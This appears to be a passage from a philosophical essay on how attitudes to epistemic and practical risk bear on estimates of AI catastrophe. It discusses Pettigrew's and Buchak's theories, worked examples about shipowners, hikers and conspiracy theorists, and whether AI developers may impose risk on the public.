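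Track records help only a little, because nobody will ever have one for predicting extinction. Forecasters do have one for the speed of AI progress, which was a large part of the disagreement. In the 2022 tournament, the experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted 2035. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. Both groups expected progress to be too slow, the superforecasters more so, which gives anyone who relied on slow progress a reason to become less confident. The result is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would kill people.

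### Personality and estimates of AI risk

There is little direct evidence on whether personality or attitudes to risk predict what people believe about AI catastrophe. Field asked his respondents about their work, knowledge and beliefs, but not about their temperament. Rosenberg and colleagues wondered how much their participants' beliefs came from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews that are hard to articulate or motives unrelated to truth, but their results don't answer that. Even a study using a standard risk questionnaire would mostly measure practical risk attitudes.

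A better study would ask the same people how probable an AI catastrophe is and also ask them many unrelated questions on which evidence is equally thin and nobody has a favourite answer, such as what caused a poorly documented ancient event. If those who gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for AI catastrophe were just as extreme about the other questions, general boldness would be a plausible explanation. If they were moderate about the others, they would have to justify their AI estimates by what they know about AI, and if they couldn't, bias would be the more likely explanation.

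## Acting on one's own prior when others bear the risk

In Pettigrew's theory, one person may rationally start with a credence of 0.04 in an AI catastrophe and another with 0.5. If the first person builds a dangerous system, the second bears the risk too. So someone who accepts that both priors are rational can still doubt whether the first person may act on hers.

Pettigrew considers the maxim that a person's choice is morally permissible if she chooses rationally, using rational credences and morally acceptable values. This would remove the doubt about acting on one's own prior when others bear the risk. Clifford's shipowner looks like a counterexample, since he sincerely believed his ship was safe and was still guilty of the deaths when it sank.

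### Two kinds of confident shipowner

Pettigrew replies that the confidence of Clifford's shipowner wasn't rational. If the owner kept his prior and ignored the ship's history of repairs, he broke the rule that people must update on all their evidence. If he switched to a more comfortable prior because the new opinion would save him money, he was still relying on the old prior when he switched, so this wasn't the fresh start that Pettigrew allows. Pettigrew compares the switch to taking a pill that makes one confident. On this account, the owner did wrong by manipulating his own opinion while he still doubted the ship.

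An owner who was bold from the beginning fares better under the theory. Suppose an overhaul counts as a loss of 1 and a wreck as a loss of 100, so he should sail only if his credence that the ship is sound is above 0.99. His prior is 0.96, and an honest survey gives a result nine times as likely if the ship is sound as if it is not. His credence rises to 0.995 and he sails. Passengers who were cautious about epistemic risk would have started at 0.5, reached 0.9 from the same survey and asked for the overhaul. The owner has not ignored any evidence or deceived anyone, so by the maxim he has done no wrong even if the ship sinks.

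### The conspiracy theorist

Fraser, in *Epistemic FOMO*, an essay on two books about conspiracy theories, describes people who are relaxed about believing falsehoods but hate to miss a truth. Such a person may admit that there is little evidence that the British royal family killed Princess Diana, and still think believing it is a bet worth taking. If James was right that how to balance finding truth against avoiding error is a matter of taste, she is not obviously irrational. Fraser's objection is instead that citizens of a democracy need a stable, shared picture of the world, and people who would rather believe falsehoods than miss truths tend to drift into separate ones.

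Kelly's model of belief doesn't go this far, since in it even someone who doesn't mind error should disbelieve an improbable claim. If the murder has a probability of 0.05 on the evidence, belief does better than disbelief only if she values knowing about a real murder more than 19 times as much as knowing that there was none. She may, but then she believes because she cares more about one answer, not because she is generally willing to risk error.

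Credences make the objection harder to avoid, because a conspiracy theory usually predicts its own cover-up. Suppose a bold woman starts with a credence of 0.9 that a vaccine is part of a plot, and ten officials in turn declare it safe. If the plot makes each declaration half as probable as it would otherwise be, her credence falls below 0.01. If the plot includes the officials and makes each declaration nine tenths as probable, her credence is still about 0.76 after she has updated on all her evidence by Bayes's rule.

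Pettigrew imagines a woman who is highly confident in a conspiracy theory about Bill Gates and hidden nanotechnology in Covid vaccines. To protect people from the vaccines, she destroys a vaccination centre's stock. As a result, a thousand vulnerable people wait an extra month, fifty catch the disease and two die. He notes that the conspiracy theories people actually hold tend to contradict themselves or the evidence. But one can construct a theory that does neither, and he accepts that a high credence in it may be rational.

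### The roped hikers

Pettigrew therefore gives up the maxim. He imagines hiking in the Scottish Highlands with a friend when mist comes down. They rope themselves together with him in the lead, and he must decide whether to press on towards the summit, risking serious injury, or go down. The two friends value the summit equally and dread injury equally, but he is bold about practical risks and his friend is very cautious. Pettigrew thinks it would be immoral to press on, because a person choosing for others must consider their attitudes to risk as well as their wishes.

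Pettigrew extends this duty to attitudes to epistemic risk. Hardly anyone the saboteur affects would accept the epistemic risk in her prior, and she should know this. So although her credence may be rational, she acts immorally when she imposes that risk on them. Pettigrew thinks we would be more inclined to permit what she did if she knew that everyone affected shared her attitude. The bold shipowner has the same duty to his passengers and should order the overhaul.

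The extension works less smoothly than the original because practical caution always gives more weight to the worse outcomes, while epistemic caution pulls a credence towards the middle, which can make a dangerous act look safer. Suppose the owner's bold prior had been 0.04 that the ship was sound, and the survey's result was 200 times as likely if the ship was sound as if it was not. His credence that it was sound would rise to 0.89, and his cautious passengers' to 0.995. If he deferred to their attitude, he would send them to sea while thinking there was more than one chance in ten that they would drown. Pettigrew admits that how to take other people's attitudes into account is a thorny question, and here the duty would have to leave the owner free to use his own credence.

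Some beliefs may do harm even if nobody acts on them. Pettigrew's example is an antisemitic conspiracy theory modified to be consistent with the evidence. He concludes that a high credence in it could be epistemically rational yet morally repugnant, and that all things considered nobody should have it. Babic thinks it is sensible to criticise the conspiracist's actions, but would have liked more discussion of the epistemic status of her beliefs.

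The complaint is fair, because most people think the saboteur is wrong about vaccines before she has hurt anyone. Pettigrew can say only that the saboteur's boldness, like the bold juror's, doesn't explain why she favours this theory over a rival. Schwarz has a stronger reply, which is that rationality requires a low prior in sceptical scenarios. A plot that explains away all the evidence against it is such a scenario, much like Descartes's deceiving demon, which Fraser calls the conspiracy theory with which modern epistemology begins. On Schwarz's view, then, the belief is irrational whether or not anyone acts on it.

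### Groups that disagree about risk

Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) distinguishes three policies for choosing on someone else's behalf. The chooser might use any rational attitude to risk, including their own, or a particular attitude that morality requires, or the attitude of the person they are choosing for. Lara Buchak's Risk Principle combines the last two. It requires us to use the other person's attitude if we know it, and otherwise to assume that they have the most risk-averse attitude within reason. Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) examines this principle in detail.

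Buchak argues that we should not expose a person to a gamble unless we have some reason to think he would take it himself. She suggests it is still reasonable to care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. With that weighting, someone choosing for a stranger would treat an even chance of 60 or nothing as worth only 10. Buchak (2026) has since argued that choosing a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people.

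In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) thinks the principle is too strict, because it would forbid a gamble even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the stranger was too cautious to want it. He also limits the duty to choices that might harm someone, since there is nothing wrong with taking a cautious friend on holiday to a city that will be either good or wonderful. When a choice could harm someone, he would average the risk attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious ones.

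In Pettigrew's example, eight hikers share a rope, and three of them would rather go down. He thinks the leader should descend. Suppose the summit is worth 10, a fall is worth −100, and the chance of success is 0.93. With Buchak's rule, three hikers who use r(p) = p² value the climb at about −4.9, and five who use r(p) = √p value it at about 6.1. If their attitudes are averaged equally, the climb is worth about 2, so they should go on. If each cautious hiker counts three times, the climb is worth about −1, so they should go down. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight the cautious should have, and in this case the answer depends on it.

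Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that the ordinary duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent explains the hikers case more simply. A surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if she knows nothing about his attitude to risk, although Pettigrew's principle implies she should worry that he might be very cautious. Consent also explains why the bold shipowner does wrong if he hides the survey result, and why he might do no wrong if the passengers read it and still buy tickets.

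Simon Blessenohl found a difficulty for every general rule of this kind. Mogensen illustrates it with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the Allais preferences. Someone must choose between two lotteries for them. In each lottery, a draw from 100 tickets decides what each person receives.

| Ticket | Lottery 1: Afryea | Lottery 1: Beom-seok | Lottery 2: Afryea | Lottery 2: Beom-seok |
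|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | nothing | $1 million | nothing |
| 90–99 | $1 million | $5 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| 100 | $1 million | nothing | nothing | $1 million |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer Lottery 1. It gives Afryea a certain million, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of five million, which he prefers to Lottery 2's 11% chance of one million. But whichever ticket comes up, the two lotteries give out the same prizes and differ only in who gets them. If Lottery 2 also pays each of them an extra dollar, it is certain to turn out better overall, yet both still prefer Lottery 1. The chooser must either go against everyone's preference or take an option that is sure to be worse overall.

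*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes a solution based on the complaints each person could make about a choice. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021), however, proves that no criterion can be rational, respect individual preferences and also ignore risk attitudes when assessing situations that involve no risk.

Mogensen thinks that anyone who wants to respect other people's attitudes must choose Lottery 1. That person is no longer trying only to bring about the best outcome. Pettigrew's method of averaging attitudes can't explain the choice, because it ranks the lotteries equally. Pettigrew replied that we have to justify to others only the attitude to risk that we use, not the choice itself. Mogensen finds this implausible, since Afryea and Beom-seok would both object to Lottery 2, and nobody could answer them by citing an attitude that doesn't favour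 that lottery.

### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew argues that a duty to be cautious for others could favour human extinction over survival. He addresses people who donate to reduce the risk of extinction because the future could contain an enormous amount of happiness. He imagines two charities, one working for a long happy future and one for a painless end to humanity, and assigns rough numbers to four possible futures. Value is measured in years of extremely happy human life, and the last two columns give the effect of a donation in units of one in ten billion.

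| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy-future charity | Painless-end charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹³ | about 0.999 | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The crucial assumption is that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one slightly more likely, because they may make the future long without making it happy. A risk-neutral donor should still support the happy-future charity, whose expected gain is about two billion happy years, but a donor who uses r(p) = p² should support the painless-end charity. She treats the one-in-a-million chance of the best future as one in a trillion and the one-in-a-billion chance of the worst as about two in a billion, so she gives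 long misery about 2,000 times the weight of long happiness. The result also holds for milder caution, such as that of a birdwatcher who prefers a guaranteed 36 new species to an even chance of 100 or none.

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew then adds the duty to give more weight to cautious people's attitudes. Since most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, even a bold donor may have to choose as a cautious one would.

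Pettigrew calls his probabilities speculative, and his argument depends on all its assumptions. He measures value only by pleasure and pain, and assumes the worst life is as bad as the best is good. If art, science and friendship add value to a happy future, and their absence adds no badness to a miserable one, even a cautious donor may prefer survival. Anyone who rejects Buchak's decision rule can reject the argument for that reason alone.

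Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the best practical reply. A person who fears a long miserable future can work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of a good future than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that people would not all agree to die out, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use violence, which would cause suffering and might make a miserable future more likely.

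Extending the argument from cautious donors to everyone else raises a separate problem, because our choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, or a different child later, with a life that is sure to be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other. Mogensen adds that a gamble has no overall value for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes, so it is unclear what respecting that person's attitude would involve.

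In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew remains agnostic about what to conclude. The example still matters for AI because caution favours survival only if extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Two equally cautious people will want different precautions if one most fears that AI will kill everyone and the other most fears that it will keep people alive in misery.

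### Developers who expect a real chance of catastrophe

Some of the people who build AI give high estimates of the danger, including Hubinger and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Hubinger's company, Anthropic. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, though that need not mean extinction. Anthropic has continued to build more powerful systems.

Boldness alone would not justify this. In the earlier illustration, even the practically bold person should wait when her credence in catastrophe is above 9.8%, and many of the others who bear the risk are much more cautious than she is.

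Anthropic argues that waiting would not be safe, because powerful AI is probably coming anyway and it is better to have developers who care about safety at the forefront. Developers can add that, if AI would cure diseases, delay would also harm people. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 12% if a careful company stays out and 10% if it takes part. If nothing else changes, everyone should want it to take part, however cautious they are. Anthropic's argument therefore doesn't depend on anyone's practical attitude to risk.

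The case for taking part depends on whether doing so lowers the danger or raises it, for instance by speeding up a race. If the effect is two percentage points either way, someone who is 90% confident that the company helps expects it to lower the risk by 1.6 points, while someone who thinks help and harm equally likely expects no change. The developer may have good evidence for her confidence, such as safety research that only people with access to the most powerful models can do. But if her confidence comes mainly from a bold prior, she is like the bold shipowner, and by Pettigrew's principle she must consider the more cautious priors of the people she puts at risk. Like the shipowner, she should also ask whether she would believe a competitor who said the same.

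*Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* (Hecht, 2021) gives some support to developers who take risks on the public's behalf. Most philosophers think that a person choosing for another must either maximise expected utility or be cautious. Hecht argues that a riskier choice is sometimes permissible, and is easier to justify when all the options are bad. If dangerous AI is coming anyway, the public has only bad options. But this defence is weaker for a company that helped create the danger than for a rescuer who finds people already in it.

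Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's explanation of the hikers leads to a stricter requirement. If the wrong is exposing people to serious harm without their consent, a company can't put it right by estimating how cautious the public is, because it is neither the public's legal proxy nor its elected representative. A government could consent or refuse on the public's behalf. It could also use an agreement that binds every company to remove the defence that the others will continue anyway, since each company that continues for that reason helps make it true for the rest.
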